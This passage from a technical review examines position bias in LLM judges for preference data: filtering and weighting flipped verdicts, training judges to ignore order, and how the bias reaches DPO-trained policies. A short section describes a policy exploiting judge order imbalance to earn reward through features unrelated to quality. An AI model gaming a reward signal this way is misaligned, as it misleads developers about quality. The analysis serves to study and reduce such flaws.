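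A filter can also drop only part of a judgment. *CriterAlign* (2026) describes a judge of code that gives a separate verdict on each criterion, and a filter that removes only the verdicts that change when the two responses are swapped. Before filtering, response A won 44.4% of the criterion verdicts and response B won 31.5%. After filtering, the split of overall winners was close to that of human judges.

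A judge that can call a tie may pick X in one order and call a tie in the other. A strict filter drops this pair, while a lenient one described in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) keeps X as the winner. In that paper's tests of judges on edited images, swapping the images reversed Qwen 3.5's verdict on 60.9% of pairs, compared with 10.5% when the researchers repeated the question without swapping them, so even a lenient filter could discard a large share of pairs.

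### What dropping does to the labels

Suppose X is better than Y by g, and the judge's order bias is b. If the two judgments are independent:

- X wins in both orders with probability sigmoid(g + b) × sigmoid(g − b)
- Y wins in both orders with probability sigmoid(−g − b) × sigmoid(−g + b)

Since sigmoid(z) / sigmoid(−z) = e^z, dividing the first line by the second gives e^(g + b) × e^(g − b) = e^(2g). The order bias cancels, but the log-odds of the kept labels are 2g, twice the true gap. With b = 1, the results are:

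| True gap | Pairs kept | Kept labels that favor the better response | Same share for one unbiased judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42% | 73% | 62% |
| 1 | 50% | 88% | 73% |
| 2 | 71% | 98% | 88% |
| 3 | 87% | 99.8% | 95% |

Each kept label reflects two verdicts that agreed, so it is more reliable than a single verdict. The reward-model loss still treats it as one ordinary verdict, so the reward model learns a gap that is too large. The same doubling would happen with an unbiased judge.

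If every label went through the filter, all the reward gaps would double and the ranking would stay the same. The developer could correct for this by halving the rewards. Without that correction, the effect would be the same as halving the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. Mixing filtered and unfiltered labels is more troublesome. If a developer used filtered AI labels for code and ordinary human labels for essays, the reward model would learn the gaps for code and essays on different scales.

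Filtering also has an advantage over averaging probabilities, because b cancels within each pair and so can differ between pairs. In the earlier invented example, averaging probabilities ranked politeness above accuracy, although accuracy was worth more (0.5 against 0.4). Filtering gives 1.0 for accuracy and 0.8 for politeness, which is the right order. Averaging log-odds also preserves the order, but filtering needs only verdicts.

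The drawback is that this filter removes close pairs at the highest rate. Suppose half of a dataset's pairs have a gap of 0.5 and half have a gap of 3. With b = 1, the close pairs would make up only a third of the data after filtering. The filter would remove many of them even without order bias, since an unbiased judge would flip on 47% of them, compared with 58% for this biased judge.

When order bias is strong, filtering leaves few labels for the number of judgments made. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict flipped on 795 of the 1,000 pairs of news summaries in *BayesJudge*. Filtering would leave 205 labels from 2,000 judgments, or nearly ten judgments per label.

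### If the two judgments are not independent

A judge at temperature zero mostly repeats itself, so the two judgments share many mistakes. In the extreme case, the judge misjudges each pair's gap g by the same amount in both orders and has no other randomness. If X wins in its worse position, it then also wins in its better one, so the filter keeps the pair with X as the winner. For a positive position bias b, this happens with probability sigmoid(g − b). The corresponding probability for Y is sigmoid(−g − b).

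With b = 1, the reward model would learn a gap of 0.5 as 0.73 and a gap of 3 as 3.89. The learned gaps are still too large, but much less than double the true ones. Without order bias, they would be correct.

The bias also no longer cancels completely. Suppose accuracy were worth 0.4 and politeness 0.5, with an order bias of 2 on accuracy and none on politeness. The filtered labels would give accuracy a value of 0.70 and politeness 0.50, ranking accuracy higher even though it is worth less. Real judges fall somewhere between full independence and perfect repetition, so filtered labels may still contain order bias.

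### What the flips contain

A flip is weak evidence about which response is better, but it suggests that the two are close, and discarding the pair loses that information. In the table above, increasing the gap from 2 to 3 barely changes the share of kept labels that favor the better response, from 98% to 99.8%, but it lowers the flip rate from 29% to 13%, which makes the two gaps easy to tell apart.

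Counting a flip as a tie, with half a win for each response, keeps this information but brings back the shrinkage. With b = 1 and a gap of 0.5, the better response gets 60% of the wins, the same as when a developer averages probabilities, and the learned gap is again 0.40. Picking the winner of each flipped pair at random gives the same average with more noise.

Dropping flips therefore stretches the gaps, and counting them fully as ties shrinks them. A weight in between can correct both errors. If the judgments are independent and b is the same on every pair, the right weight for a flipped pair with a 50:50 label is:

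weight = 2 / (e^b + e^(−b))

This gives the true gap, whatever its size. The weight is 1 without order bias, 0.65 if b is 1, and 0.27 if b is 2.

We can estimate the position bias b from the flips by taking half the natural logarithm of the number that favor the first position divided by the number that favor the second. On news summaries, GPT-4o-mini had 27 flips that favored the first position and 273 that favored the second. This gives a b of −1.16, close to the −1.14 that *BayesJudge* estimated by a more elaborate method. GPT-4o-mini's flips should therefore get a weight of about 0.57.

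Because DPO needs a winner and a loser, developers often discard ties, which *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) calls wasteful. In experiments on translation and summarization, adding ties to ordinary DPO made the policy worse. The researchers avoided this by replacing the Bradley–Terry model with extensions of it that give ties their own probability. One of these, published by Davidson in 1970, is:

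P(tie) = ν√(p_i p_j) / (p_i + p_j + ν√(p_i p_j))

Here p_i and p_j are the strengths of the two responses, and ν controls how common ties are. If the two judgments are independent, flips follow this formula exactly, with ν = e^b + e^(−b) and the score gaps doubled. The version of DPO based on Davidson's model should therefore also suit flipped pairs, although the paper tested it on ties.

### Do the missing pairs matter?

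Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that flips on close pairs usually do little harm to a ranking. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-likelihoods of the two possible verdicts differ by the gap between the items' scores, so a wrong verdict is stronger evidence against the true ranking when the gap is larger. The flip rate counts every flip equally, so it mostly reflects flips on close pairs.

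They tested this by having six judges compare 200 school texts by readability and 200 student essays by quality, with every pair shown in both orders, and checking each judge's ranking against a human one. Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, the correlation between consistency and ranking accuracy was 0.90 for the most lopsided quarter of pairs, 0.25 for the closest quarter, and 0.56 for all pairs together. The correlation for all pairs was not statistically significant with only 12 cases.

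Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict on only 22% of the school-text pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet the two models' rankings were about equally accurate (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69 with the human ranking).

This suggests that a filter that mainly removes close pairs may do little harm to a ranking of texts that differ widely in quality. It is weaker evidence that the filter is harmless when training on several responses from the same policy, where most pairs are close. Brocai and Becker also treated flips as ties and did not test dropping them. They acknowledge that Gemma 3 4B can't order the texts in the middle of the ranking, and they expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve.

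Discarding pairs whose verdict flips can greatly change how strong a preference appears. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Žatuchin, 2026) reanalyzes an experiment by Laurito and colleagues on "AI–AI bias", the tendency of language models to prefer descriptions written by a language model to those written by a person. The experiment measured the share of trials in which one model chose a particular model's text over the human one. In the 27 runs with enough information to check, position decided the choice for 8% to 84% of the items, with a median of 40%. Removing those items changed the share by 14.5 percentage points on average and by 42.4 at most.

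The changes are large because when position decides an item, each side wins once, which pulls the share towards 50%. This can create a false difference between judges. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions 19.5 points less often than the other judges chose them, but position had decided 72% of Llama's items and only 26% of the others'. On the remaining items, Llama chose its own descriptions 1.9 points more often than the other judges did.

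Discarding the pairs that flipped was useful there, but the share calculated from the remaining pairs describes only the 28% of items on which Llama had a stable preference. Žatuchin recommends recording the position in every trial and modeling the pull towards 50% rather than removing it.

Filtering can make a judge look more accurate for a similar reason. In the example with equal numbers of pairs at gaps of 0.5 and 3, single judgments in random order would be right 76% of the time, while the labels kept by the filter would be right 91% of the time. That gain comes partly from requiring two verdicts to agree and partly from dropping hard pairs. *Rehearse* (2026), which uses judges to predict whether changes to an AI experiment will work, therefore reports both the share of pairs whose verdicts were kept and the accuracy of those verdicts. Requiring agreement in both orders also reduced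 the spread between runs from 5.1 to 1.7 points.

### Training on filtered and unfiltered data

A fair test would train one model on filtered pairs and another on the same number of unfiltered pairs. Otherwise, the test can't separate the benefit of cleaner labels from the harm of having fewer.

In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to discarding pairs whose verdict flips. They had Qwen2.5-Max compare answers from 14 models in both orders, then removed verdicts that were part of inconsistent rankings, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which left about 80% of the data. They trained small judges on the cleaned data, on all the data and on a random 80% of it.

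On one of the five test sets, 45% of responses were involved in such inconsistencies when the judge was trained on the cleaned data, compared with 62% for the full data and 61% for the random 80%. The improvement therefore did not come from training on less data. The judge's agreement with people barely changed, averaging 67.1% with the cleaned data and 66.5% with the full data.

When a pair's verdict flipped and the two responses had different overall records, this filter kept the verdict that matched those records instead of discarding the pair. That verdict still went to the response in the position the judge favored, so a model trained on the cleaned data could still learn some order bias.

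Two experiments that filtered training data by human disagreement or reward-model scores also suggest that some filtering helps. Wang and colleagues found that a reward model trained on HelpSteer2-Preference scored 93.7 on RewardBench without the 10% of pairs on which annotators disagreed most, and 92.7 with them. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) compared equal-sized training sets for a judge, one chosen at random and the other with a reward model. Filtering clearly improved some datasets but had less effect on others.

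Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the selection of easy pairs more directly in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. They divided a dataset into easy, medium and hard pairs by the difference between the two responses' ratings, and drew 5,000 pairs from each group. Llama 3 8B performed best when trained with DPO on the easy pairs and worst when trained on the hard ones, possibly because training on two similar responses can lower the probability of both, including the preferred one. Favoring easy pairs may therefore help DPO even though it distorts the data.

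After DPO on the easier pairs, the researchers trained the model to imitate the preferred responses from the hardest pairs, of which there were about 7,400. This gave a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, than discarding those pairs. The full method reached 14.4%, against 9.4% for ordinary DPO, but it did worse than ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests (16.6% against 20.4%). Treating about half the dataset as hard reduced the AlpacaEval win rate to 3.8%, so the method depends heavily on the developer's cutoff for hard pairs.

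Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, compared filtering with softer treatments of human labels. One version dropped the annotations that people had marked "not confident" or "random guess". Their own method, RGPO, estimates how reliable each annotator is, uses this to infer new labels, drops the ties, and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. These are the win rates after DPO with Llama 3 8B:

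| Treatment of the labels | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Low-confidence annotations dropped | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Weights only | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| New labels only | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| RGPO (new labels and weights) | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Confidence filtering helped modestly on two measures and slightly hurt the third. It removed only 1,712 of 41,844 annotations, about 4%, so large effects were unlikely. Because it filtered on stated confidence and not on order, it may also have kept judgments from annotators who were confident but had a strong order bias. The weights helped only in combination with the new labels, which suggests that the benefit of weighting labels instead of discarding them depends on how accurately one can estimate which labels to trust.

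Flipped pairs may be the most useful ones for training a judge to ignore order. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) describes a filter that keeps only the examples on which a model's answer changes with the order. The researchers chose these because they provide the strongest signal for learning to give the same answer in every order.

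## Can judges be trained to ignore order?

Training can make a judge much less sensitive to order but usually leaves some of the bias. A more consistent judge isn't always more accurate, because it can learn to make the same mistake in both orders.

### Training on both orders

The simplest method is swap augmentation. The developer adds a copy of each labeled pair with the responses swapped and the label changed to match, so "Response 1" becomes "Response 2". Each position then wins exactly half the time, so favoring one doesn't improve a judge's accuracy on the training data.

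Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B on HelpSteer2-Preference to read two responses, write a justification and name the better one. To teach the judge to ignore order, they added copies of the training pairs with the responses swapped. The judge scored 88.1 on RewardBench with the swapped copies and 86.8 without them.

This score measures accuracy, not the flip rate, so it doesn't show that the judge became less sensitive to order. The swapped copies also doubled the training data, which may have helped by itself. The gain came mainly from difficult chat questions, where the score rose from 76.1 to 82.2, while scores for ordinary chat and reasoning fell slightly. There was also little imbalance to correct, since Response 2 had won only about 53% of the decided pairs.

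Swap augmentation should discourage order bias even on pairs that the judge can't tell apart. Suppose the judge's log-odds for the correct response are g + b when it comes first and g − b when it comes second. The average training loss over the two copies is:

−½ log sigmoid(g + b) − ½ log sigmoid(g − b)

For any difference in quality g that the judge sees, the loss is lowest when the order bias b is 0. If g is 0, the loss is 0.69 when b is 0 and 1.13 when b is 2.

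Reinforcement learning doesn't have this effect if the judge is rewarded only for correct verdicts. When g is 0, the judge is right half the time whatever b is, so changing b doesn't raise its average reward. Order bias changes the verdict most often on these pairs.

### Rewarding verdicts that are right in both orders

A stricter reward can fix this. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained judges on 22,000 synthetic pairs in which the better response was known, such as a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. It used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

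The ordinary reward was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The consistency reward was 1 if the judge was right in both orders and 0 otherwise.

The two rewards treat uninformed judges very differently. Suppose length has nothing to do with quality:

| Judge | Average ordinary reward | Average consistency reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first response | 0.50 | 0 |
| Picks at random each time | 0.50 | 0.25 |
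| Always picks the longer response | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The consistency reward therefore discourages order bias even when the judge can't identify the better response. But it also encourages such a judge to use any rule that ignores order, including a bad one.

Whitehouse and colleagues compared the rewards using Llama 3.1 8B and PPE Correctness, a benchmark of about 12,700 pairs with checkable answers. The judges ran without random sampling:

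| Training | Accuracy, averaged over both orders | Flip rate | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 44.1% | 30.2% |
| Each pair in one random order | 58.0% | 36.7% | 38.3% |
| Each pair in both orders | 58.8% | 36.8% | 39.1% |
| Both orders, with the consistency reward | 58.3% | 28.7% | 43.9% |

Using both orders instead of one random order barely changed the flip rate, probably because random order already balances the positions. The consistency reward lowered the flip rate by 8 points. It also raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders, a measure that *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) calls consistent accuracy.

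Average accuracy fell slightly, however. That average counts a pair as half right if the judge gets it right in only one order, so we can calculate from the table that the share of pairs it got right in neither order rose from about 22% to 27%. The consistency reward turned flips into consistent mistakes about as often as into consistent correct verdicts.

Results on JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs, suggest that the order bias reversed under the consistency reward. The judge trained with the ordinary reward and both orders was right on 63% of pairs in the original order and 51% after the swap. With the consistency reward, it was right on 52% and 65%. Gaps like these arise when a judge favors one position and the better response is in that position more often in one order than in the other. The flip rate barely changed, from 27.7% with the ordinary reward to 26.0% with the consistency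 reward.

Larger judges flipped less on PPE Correctness, but the problem was still substantial. A 70B Llama judge flipped 21.9% of the time and a 32B Qwen judge 14.5%.

Whitehouse and colleagues also used the same pairs to train judges that score each response separately, rewarding them for giving the better response the higher score. Order can't affect these scores, but the judge can give both responses the same score. The 8B version was right on 53.8% of PPE Correctness pairs and tied on 9.4%. Counting ties as half right gives an accuracy of 58.5%, almost the same as that of the pairwise judges. A developer who doesn't need a direct comparison could therefore avoid order bias with little loss of accuracy, at least on questions with checkable answers.

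Consistency rewards can cover more than order. *FairJudge* (2026) describes a judge trained with GRPO to give stable verdicts across evaluation settings and to ignore changes such as those in answer order, length and formatting.

### Training a judge of creative writing

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Alibaba trained a pairwise judge for creative writing, which usually has no checkable answer. The judge writes criteria for the task, critiques both responses and scores each from 0 to 10. The team later used the judge to train writing models.

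They began by teaching a base model, Qwen3 32B, to write these critiques:

1. They took 1,000 pairs with known human preferences and put each in both orders.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a critique and scores for each of the 2,000 prompts. It gave the first response the higher score about 60% of the time.
3. They kept a pair only if Claude's scores matched the human preference in both orders, which left 500 pairs.
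4. They trained the model on the 1,000 critiques of those pairs, including both orders of each.

This filter is stricter than ordinary consistency filtering, which keeps a pair even if the judge is wrong both times. It also lets us bound Claude's flip rate. If ties were rare, choosing the first response 60% of the time means that flips favoring the first position outnumbered flips favoring the second by 20% of all pairs, so at least 20% of pairs flipped. At most 50% did, because Claude judged half the pairs correctly both times.

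The starting data favored neither position, but the newly trained judge leaned towards the second response. Balanced data evidently doesn't guarantee a balanced judge after one short round of training. Kirin's small network also had a strong order bias early in training, even though the replies appeared in random order.

Reinforcement learning then moved the share of verdicts favoring the first position towards 50%. The judge received a reward of 1 for choosing the response that people preferred and −1 for choosing the other, with a smaller reward for a correct verdict if the two responses' scores were less than 2 points apart. But the share still varied considerably from one training batch to the next.

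To steady it, Jia and colleagues changed how much the judge learned from each correct verdict:

- if the better response came first, they multiplied the update by the number of verdicts for the second position, divided by half the batch size
- if it came second, they multiplied the update by the number of verdicts for the first position, divided by half the batch size

Suppose 60 of the 100 verdicts in a batch favor the first response. Correct verdicts for the first response then get a weight of 40 / 50 = 0.8, and correct verdicts for the second get 60 / 50 = 1.2. The judge therefore learns more from correct verdicts for the position it chose less often in that batch. This weighting visibly reduced the variation between batches.

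A judge can pick the first option 50% of the time on average and still give inconsistent verdicts, because opposite biases can cancel out. A judge that always picked the first of two stories and the second of two poems would average 50% on an even mix of story and poem pairs, but its verdict on every pair would change if the order were swapped.

The weight depends only on batch totals, so it can't identify which pairs flip. It would leave such a judge unchanged in any batch with equal numbers of stories and poems. Jia and colleagues report the share of verdicts for the first position but not the flip rate, so it isn't clear how consistent their judge became.

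Their training may also have missed the strongest cases of order bias. It dropped any prompt on which the judge's sampled verdicts were all right or all wrong, because GRPO learns from differences between those verdicts. If each order counts as a separate prompt, as it did in the starting data, a judge that always picks the first response in a pair will always be right in one order and always wrong in the other, so training drops both prompts. Late in training, it was dropping more than 95% of prompts, and the team stopped early because continuing would have been too slow.

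The finished judge agreed with human preferences on 57.5% of creative writing pairs and 54.8% of everyday writing pairs, such as text messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 53.0% and 46.8%. The team's scalar reward model did better, at 64.7% and 62.8%, but it was trained on about 200,000 pairs, compared with about 10,000 for the judge.

### Training on longer lists

Some developers create preference data by having a model score several responses in one prompt, then labeling the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) measured how often shuffling the responses changes which ones get these labels.

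They showed the model each list in ten random orders. Their measure, pair flip, is how often two of those orders lead to a different chosen response, a different rejected response, or both. Four responses allow 12 combinations of chosen and rejected, so picking at random would give a pair flip of 92%. With two responses it would be 50%, so pair flip can't be compared directly with the flip rates above.

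The researchers trained Qwen3 4B to grade responses from 0 to 3, using about 30,700 prompts with four responses each. The untrained model supplied the target grades. They compared several methods, including these four:

- In single-order training, the model learns to reproduce the grades from one order.
- In order-averaging, the target for each response is its average grade over ten orders.
- In permutation augmentation, the model sees shuffled copies of each list, all with the same targets.
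- In order-consistency supervised fine-tuning (OC-SFT), their own method, the model sees two shuffled copies. It learns to match the target on one copy and to give similar grades on both.

If a response gets grades of s_1 and s_2 in the two copies, with a mean of m and a target of y, its OC-SFT loss is:

(s_1 − y)² + λ × ½ × [(s_1 − m)² + (s_2 − m)²]

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second, scaled by λ, penalizes disagreement. For grades of 2.4 and 1.8, a target of 2.0 and a λ of 1, the loss is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. Both terms are needed. Without the first, the model became consistent, but its scores no longer reflected quality.

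Permutation augmentation also penalizes disagreement between the grades given in different orders, because the squared error averaged over several orders equals the squared error of the mean grade plus the variance between orders. OC-SFT's advantage is that the developer can adjust this penalty separately.

| Training | Pair flip on RewardBench 2 | Average pair flip on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
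| None | 76% | 88% |
| Single-order | 76% | 87% |
| Order-averaging | 50% | 72% |
| Permutation augmentation | 45% | 71% |
| OC-SFT | 36% | 66% |

Single-order training barely helped, probably because the model learned the order effects in the targets. The largest improvement came from using several orders instead of one, whether in the targets or in the lists. The explicit penalty in OC-SFT reduced pair flip further, but on RewardBench 2 the selection still changed 36% of the time.

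RewardBench 2 gives the clearest result because its four responses fit in one prompt. The other benchmarks have six to eight responses, which the researchers split between prompts, so shuffling also changes which responses the model sees together. They chose λ based only on ranking quality, so a larger value might reduce pair flip further.

OC-SFT takes less compute to run than averaging but is not clearly more consistent on this task. Averaging the untrained model's grades over ten orders gave an average pair flip of 64%, slightly better than OC-SFT's 66%, but took ten times as much compute for scoring. Frohmann and colleagues also tried adapting PINE, which removes order from the model's computation, but in a test on search results this made the ranking worse and less stable.

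How the software breaks ties can matter even more. GPT-5.4 gave both candidates the same grade in nearly half of all pairs. Its average pair flip was 49% when a fixed rule broke the ties and 85% when ties went to the earlier response. A developer who sorts responses by grade could therefore introduce an order bias without realizing it.

These results may not carry over to ordinary pairwise judges, since every list had at least four responses. Random shuffling also shows how the model behaves in typical orders, not in the worst ones.

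### Does consistency bring accuracy?

A judge can become more consistent without learning anything about which response is better. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) shows this with sets of rules instead of response order. A judge's verdict on a whole set should follow from its verdicts on the individual rules. Training rewarded the judge when its verdict on a set followed from the original model's verdicts on the individual rules, whether or not those were correct. The share of inconsistent verdicts fell from 70.9% to 37.5%.

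They note that training the individual verdicts to match the verdict on the set would be equally valid. Likewise, if a judge prefers X in one order and Y in the other, changing either verdict would make the judge consistent, and only outside information can show which verdict is wrong.

Consistency does improve accuracy when order is causing many of the mistakes. Frohmann and colleagues measured how often the top-scoring response was a correct one:

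| Benchmark | Untrained, one order | Untrained, ten orders averaged | OC-SFT, one order |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 59.4% | 71.1% | 68.3% |
| PPE mathematics | 75.4% | 83.4% | 81.2% |
| PPE general knowledge | 66.2% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| RM-Bench | 70.9% | 71.1% | 71.2% |

On RewardBench 2, OC-SFT raised accuracy by about 9 points, while single-order training didn't raise it, so the gain is probably due to consistency. On mathematics, single-order training alone reached 80.6%, so most of the gain there was due to something other than consistency.

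On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can ignore style and notice small errors, training reduced the share of prompts on which the order of the responses determined whether the judge's top choice was correct. That share fell from 58% to 50%, but accuracy hardly changed. Averaging over ten orders hadn't improved accuracy either, which suggests that order was not the main cause of the mistakes. A developer could run the same check before training a judge, because if averaging over several orders doesn't make the judge more accurate, training it to ignore order probably won't either.

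## How much of the bias reaches the trained policy?

None of the studies below directly measures how much of the bias reaches the trained policy. They suggest that order bias makes training less effective when the order is random, and that order imbalance could teach the policy a strong preference for a feature unrelated to quality. If a pairwise judge supplies the reward during training, the effect depends on how the developer arranges the comparisons.

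### The experiment that would answer the question

The ideal experiment would use one set of response pairs and one order-biased judge. The researchers would collect labels for the same pairs in four ways:

- in an imbalanced order
- in one random order
- in both orders, averaging the results
- in both orders, discarding the flips

To measure how much of the bias reaches the policy, researchers could train a policy on each set of labels using the same training setup, repeat this with several random seeds, and have an evaluator without order bias compare the policies. Kern and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the layout of labeling tasks, but they trained classifiers instead of policies.

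Two studies come fairly close to measuring how much order bias reaches the policy. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* describes a judge that reads every pair in both orders. DPO used only the pairs with consistent verdicts, while online reinforcement learning used the average of the two verdicts, so each response earned 0, ½ or 1. After online training, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 55.4 on tests of instruction following and open-ended answers, compared with 52.3 when another judge supplied the reward and 46.8 before training. But the two judges differed in much more than their handling of order, and the main comparisons include no policy trained on verdicts from a single order.

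Xu, Zuo and colleagues at ByteDance (*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, 2025) rewarded a policy for beating a fixed reference answer. The reward was the judge's probability that the policy's response was better, averaged over both orders. A 70B policy trained this way scored 52.3 on the company's internal tests, compared with 50.9 for one trained with a scalar reward model, and it did better on six of eight public benchmarks. They changed the type of judge and added the reference answers at the same time, so the gain may have nothing to do with order. When they varied only how they chose the reference answers, a smaller model's overall score ranged from 39.2 to 41.7.

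### Noisier labels

Suppose a judge sees each pair once, in random order. If swapping the order would flip its verdict on a pair, one order gives the right label and the other the wrong one, so half of these pairs get the wrong label. A flip rate of 20% therefore makes about 10% of all labels wrong, and a flip rate of 60% makes about 30% wrong.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how reversed labels affect a policy. They took 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, reversed up to 30% of the labels at random, and trained a 1.5B Qwen model on them with DPO. They then used a scalar reward model to compare each policy's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of policies trained by DPO on the original labels. The reward model scored one answer at a time, so the order of the answers couldn't affect the result.

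These are the win rates, averaged over three runs:

| Training method | No labels reversed | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The researchers gave cDPO and rDPO the true share of reversed labels, but these methods treat every pair alike. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO adjust individual pairs, giving less weight to a label or reversing it when it conflicts with the policy's ranking. Their win rates didn't fall as the number of reversed labels grew.

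PLC-DPO and RW-DPO's advantage over ordinary DPO may not come from identifying reversed labels. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on reversed pairs no more often than chance, yet it did as well as RW-DPO, whose corrections were better targeted. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been reversed.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that DPO policies did worse when the training data included pairs whose chosen response had a lower reward-model score than the rejected one. This also suggests that wrong labels harm policies, although the pairs were filtered by score rather than by the order of the responses.

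### Do wrong labels on close pairs cost less?

Random reversals affect all pairs equally, whereas order bias mostly changes verdicts on close ones. Luo and colleagues' results may therefore overstate the harm from order bias. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two kinds of error shrink the learned quality gaps differently:

| True gap | Learned gap with 10% of labels reversed | Learned gap with an order bias of 1 and random order |
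|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 2.61 |

The two are almost identical on close pairs, but random reversals do much more damage when one response is clearly better, because they create what looks like strong evidence for the worse one.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, drop the assumption that every label is equally likely to be wrong. They let the probability of a reversal, ε, differ from pair to pair. If the true probability of preferring X is p, the probability of a label for X is:

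(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

One method estimates ε, the probability that a pair's label is wrong, from the lengths of the responses, how predictable the text is to the policy, and how far apart the policy's implicit rewards for the two responses are. When ε is 0.5, the label is as likely to be wrong as right, and the method ignores the pair.

Ordinary DPO still learns from a wrong label on a close pair, but the size of its update helps to explain why such a label might do less harm. The update is proportional to 1 minus the probability that the policy's implicit reward assigns to the label. If the policy has already learned the true reward gaps, a wrong label gets a weight of 0.62 when the gap is 0.5 and 0.95 when the gap is 3. The wrong label on the lopsided pair therefore causes a larger update, and towards a much worse response.

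Each error on a close pair may therefore do less harm, but close pairs may produce many more errors, as the SAGE study found when all the answers came from the same model. Researchers could test directly whether each error does less harm by reversing equal numbers of labels on close and lopsided pairs and comparing the resulting policies.

The harm from reversals also varies with the setup. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10% increase in reversals can reduce the win rate by 30%. That is far more than the fall from 50.0% to 45.9% in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

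Wrong labels are also hard to find in close pairs. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label is equally likely beforehand to be correct or reversed, even someone who knew the true gap would misclassify it with probability 1 / (1 + e^gap). That is 38% for a gap of 0.5 and 5% for a gap of 3. Judging the pair in the other order adds information that reweighting a single label cannot.

### Why imbalance is easier to exploit than position

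A policy normally has no information about whether the judge will see its response first or second. If the order is random, the response's position is an advantage half the time and a disadvantage half the time, whatever the policy writes. A policy trained to debate, however, may have information about whether it is speaking first or last, and can adapt its argument accordingly.

Order imbalance can tie winning to a feature the policy controls, such as headings in the earlier example. The policy can then earn more reward by using headings, even if the developer randomizes the order in every later comparison or uses a scalar reward model.

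Training can greatly amplify a small false gap. A penalty with strength β keeps the policy close to its starting point. As *BA-DPO* explains, adding c to the reward for a feature multiplies the policy's odds of using it, with everything else in the response unchanged, by:

e^(c / β)

Suppose β is 0.1, the judge's order bias is 1, and responses with some feature come first in 60% of their comparisons with responses that lack it. The false reward gap is 0.19, which would multiply the odds of the feature appearing by about 6.7 at the end of an ideal training run. A feature that originally appeared in half of the policy's responses would then appear in 87% of them. If responses with the feature came first in 90% of the comparisons, it would appear almost always. Real training usually stops before it reaches this limit.

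*BA-DPO* provides the best evidence for such amplification, from a bias planted in its labels. It added a first name to the end of each UltraFeedback response, associated with women or men and with Black or white people. Sixty simulated annotators then compared the responses, with an average bias of about 1 in log-odds towards names associated with women and towards names associated with Black people. An order bias of 1 would create a false gap of the same size if the favored kind of response always came first.

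DPO raised the probability that the 0.5B policy gave to women's names from 0.498 to 0.964, and to names associated with Black people from 0.517 to 0.991. The results for an 8B model were similar. A developer who looked only at general measures of quality could have missed this, because the policies also improved on a reward model's score with the signatures removed.

Real biases don't always reach the policy this clearly. The researchers also used MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences in which annotators preferred longer responses about as strongly as responses with Markdown formatting (0.99 and 0.98 in log-odds). DPO increased the 0.5B policy's average response length from 289 to 385 tokens, but it raised the share of responses with Markdown only from 58.3% to 61.8%, which was within the variation between runs.

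The policy had still learned something about formatting. Its implicit reward predicted the annotators' choices better when only one response used Markdown than when both or neither did. The reward can therefore contain a false gap that doesn't clearly change what the policy writes.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives another example of uneven transfer. After DPO on labels from each of three ordinary reward models, Gemma 2's responses were 16% to 26% longer, and the measure of bold text rose by 26% to 43%. But use of exclamation marks rose with one reward model and fell with the other two.

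Penalizing one feature may also shift the problem to another. In the MultiPref experiment, a strong penalty on length cut the average response to 138 tokens but raised the Markdown rate to 70%. If order imbalance has favored one model's responses, penalizing their headings may lead the policy to adopt phrases that model often uses instead.

The method in *BA-DPO* removed 81% to 95% of the shift caused by the planted biases. It adds a separate bias term to the DPO loss, so that this term, rather than the policy, can fit the annotators' preference for the names. But the researchers had to specify which feature to correct, and length fell only about halfway back to its original level.

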